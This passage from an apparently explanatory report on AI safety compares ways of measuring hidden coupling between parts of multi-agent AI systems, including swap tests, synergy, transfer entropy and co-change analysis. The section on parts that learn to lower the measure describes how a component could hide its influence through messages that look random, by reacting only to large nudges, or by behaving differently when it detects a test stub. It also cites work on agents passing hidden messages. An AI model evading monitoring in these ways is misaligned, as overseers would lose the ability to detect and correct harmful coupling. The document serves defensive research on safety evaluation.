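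High synergy isn't necessarily a bad sign. In Riedl's groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl also tried four other models, and the smallest, Llama 8B, largely failed to develop the coordination that the larger ones showed. Synergy may therefore increase with capability, but this evidence comes from a single task.

There is some evidence that synergy measured inside a single model affects its performance. Riedl and Rosas describe a study in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used synergy to rank a language model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Disabling high-synergy heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

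### Swap tests

A *swap test* measures influence by replacing one part and observing the others:

1. Run the system many times on the same tasks and record what each part does.
2. Repeat the runs without changing anything, to see how much behaviour varies by chance.
3. Replace one part with another model or with a *stub*, a simple stand-in that gives fixed or recorded answers, and run the tasks again.
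4. Compare the change in every other part with the chance variation.

The choice of stand-in determines which channels the test can detect. A stub that replays the original part's messages with the same timing leaves the listed interface unchanged but uses hardly any memory or computing power. If a neighbour then behaves differently, the influence must have come through an unlisted channel.

The swarm experiments with planted records were a swap test on one listed channel, and researchers can test hidden channels the same way. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to exchange information without putting it into words. When the experimenters removed, mismatched or replaced the hidden messages and left the receiving agent otherwise unchanged, its behavior changed in the direction they had predicted.

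Swapping one part at a time can miss joint effects, as it did in Thompson's circuit. Two models with the same training data may also share an error, so exchanging one for the other would not reveal it. A short test misses slow adaptation. An unfamiliar stand-in can produce a reaction that the original part never would, so developers should try several before concluding that two parts are tightly coupled.

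### Files that keep changing together

Software teams can search their records for undeclared links. In *Detecting Software Modularity Violations* (2011), Sunny Wong, Yuanfang Cai and colleagues compared the files that should change together, according to a program's declared structure, with the files that programmers had changed together.

Suppose a project has 1,000 recorded updates. File A appears in 40 of them, file B in 50, and both in 30. If the files were unrelated, they would appear together in about two. If neither file declares a dependency on the other, they may share an unwritten assumption, such as a date format.

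Wong's group tested the method on successive releases of two large programs, Hadoop and Eclipse. Developers later reorganized many of the places it had flagged, or recognized them as design problems. The method therefore has some record of giving early warning, though of code that was hard to maintain and not of dangerous behaviour.

An AI developer could apply the same method to prompts, model versions and tool settings. If each new version of a translator requires rewriting the prompt of the part that reads its translations, the two are coupled even if the interface never changes. But the method needs a long history of updates, and it can't find a dependency that has never led to an edit. Routine edits to many files at once can also make unrelated files look coupled.

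### A proposed direct test

The measures so far are indirect, because a safety case depends on whether results for the parts predict results for the whole. The following direct test is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Choose a setting that controls how hard the parts optimize, such as the number of options each one searches.
2. At several values of this setting, assemble a few dozen systems from different versions of the parts.
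3. Record how each part does alone and how each complete system does, including any harm it causes.
4. At the weakest value, fit a rule that predicts whole-system results from part-level results.
5. Apply the rule at stronger values, and stop strengthening the parts if its errors grow.

The two trading programs from earlier show what a warning could look like. Here the rule is simply that each program will be as active in the pair as it is alone:

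| Responsiveness k | Activity alone | Activity together | Activity alone as a share of activity together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.67 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 19 | 19 | 380 | 5% |

A developer who had tested only the first three values could draw a straight line through the shares and see it reach zero at k = 20, the value at which the pair stops having a settled level.

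Real systems will rarely be this regular. In the timetable example, searches of ten or a thousand options rarely pushed the neighbour out of memory, but a search of a million almost always did, and no sensible extrapolation from the first two results would have predicted that. The test also requires running complete systems, which part-level checks are supposed to avoid, though it needs only a sample at each setting.

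### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses | Use on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence matrix | A way to shift each part and record the others | Feedback that is growing | Sharp thresholds, joint effects, errors that build up without a loop | Small tests on language-model teams |
| Relative gain array | The effect of every action on every target | Parts that will reverse each other's effects | One-way influence, timing, parts without a set target | No published test found |
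| Transfer entropy | Long records and a sound baseline | Directed influence in normal operation | Joint influence, if measured in pairs; shared trends can mislead it | Learning agents and attack detection |
| Synergy | Long records and a choice of definition | Joint effects that no single part reveals | Larger combinations; whether the effect is harmful | Groups of ten agents playing one game |
| Swap tests | Stand-ins and many repeated runs | Influence through listed and unlisted channels | Shared errors, slow adaptation, joint effects if swapped singly | Several experiments on language models |
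| Undeclared co-change | A long history of updates | Links that developers forgot to declare | Problems nobody has fixed yet | No published test found |
| Prediction from parts to whole (proposal) | Whole-system runs at several strengths | Part-level checks losing their value | Sudden changes beyond the tested range | Not yet tried |

Swap tests come closest to meeting both requirements for a warning, because they can detect unlisted channels and developers can repeat them as the parts get stronger. Monitoring with transfer entropy takes fewer resources once a system is running, so it could help developers decide which parts to swap.

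### Baselines, large systems and rare events

No measure has an established normal range for AI systems, so a single reading is hard to interpret. Developers can compare it with earlier readings from the same system, but that only helps if the earlier version was safe.

The lack of a baseline matters more in large systems. With 100 parts, an influence matrix has 9,900 entries, excluding each part's influence on itself. If no part influences any other, testing each entry at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 495 false links. Small measurement errors also add up across a row. If they average 0.02 per entry, ignoring signs, a row sum comes to about 2 when the true value is 0, so noise alone can set off the row-sum test. The largest eigenvalue comes to only about 0.25 if the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

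Swapping one part reveals its influence on all the others, so testing 100 parts takes only 100 swaps. Testing every pair for joint effects takes 4,950, and testing every triple takes 161,700. Developers could reduce the number of tests by grouping parts first. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) separates a table of interactions by order of magnitude, joins the most strongly linked parts into groups, and then looks for weaker links between the groups. But it sets a group's influence on an outside part equal to the largest influence of any one member. If ten members each push the outside part by 0.1, the group's influence would count as 0.1, although together they could push it by 1.

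Measuring the rate of a rare event takes many runs, whatever the size of the system. Suppose replacing a part doubles the rate at which a neighbouring part fails. If the rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, detecting the change at the usual significance level and power takes about 200 runs of each version of the system. If it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, detecting it takes about 235,000 runs of each. Developers can deliberately create dangerous conditions to make failures more frequent, but they have to know which conditions to create.

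### Parts that learn to lower the measure

If developers penalize a measure of coupling during training, a part can lower the measure while keeping its influence. As in the payment example, two parts could each send a third part a message that looks random, while the difference between the messages determines what the third part does. The transfer entropy from each sender would be zero, even though together they would control the third part completely. A part could also ignore small nudges and respond fully to large ones, or act independently whenever it recognized a stub.

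A tightly coupled system can pass a coupling test even if none of its parts intends to deceive. Suppose a test fails to flag 5 per cent of tightly coupled versions, and developers keep producing new versions until one passes. If every version is tightly coupled, one will probably still pass within 14 attempts. Keeping the measure out of the training score doesn't prevent this, because the developers still use it to choose a version.

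One defence is to keep some tests out of training and selection, and to use them only to decide whether to investigate. Developers can also vary the stand-ins and the size of the nudges, so a part can't pass by adapting to one version of the test. A measure of harm in the whole system is harder to evade through a hidden channel, provided people can recognize the harm.

### Whether any measure works as a warning

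Researchers have tried influence matrices, transfer entropy, synergy and swap tests on AI systems. Nobody seems to have shown that, as the parts optimize harder, any of these measures reliably rises before checks on the parts stop predicting how the whole system behaves. Most of the studies had other aims. Papadopoulos and Psannis tested whether a measure detects influence correctly, and Riedl examined how groups coordinate. CASPIAN is the closest to a working alarm, but it was evaluated on deliberate attacks, which have a starting point that a gradual rise in coupling may lack.

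To validate a measure, researchers would need many systems with parts of increasing strength, including some that fail and some that don't. They would have to choose the alarm threshold on one set of systems and test it on another, then report how early the alarms came and how many were false. The rankings by Parks and Alharthi come closest to such a test, and one of their predictions was the exact reverse of the result.
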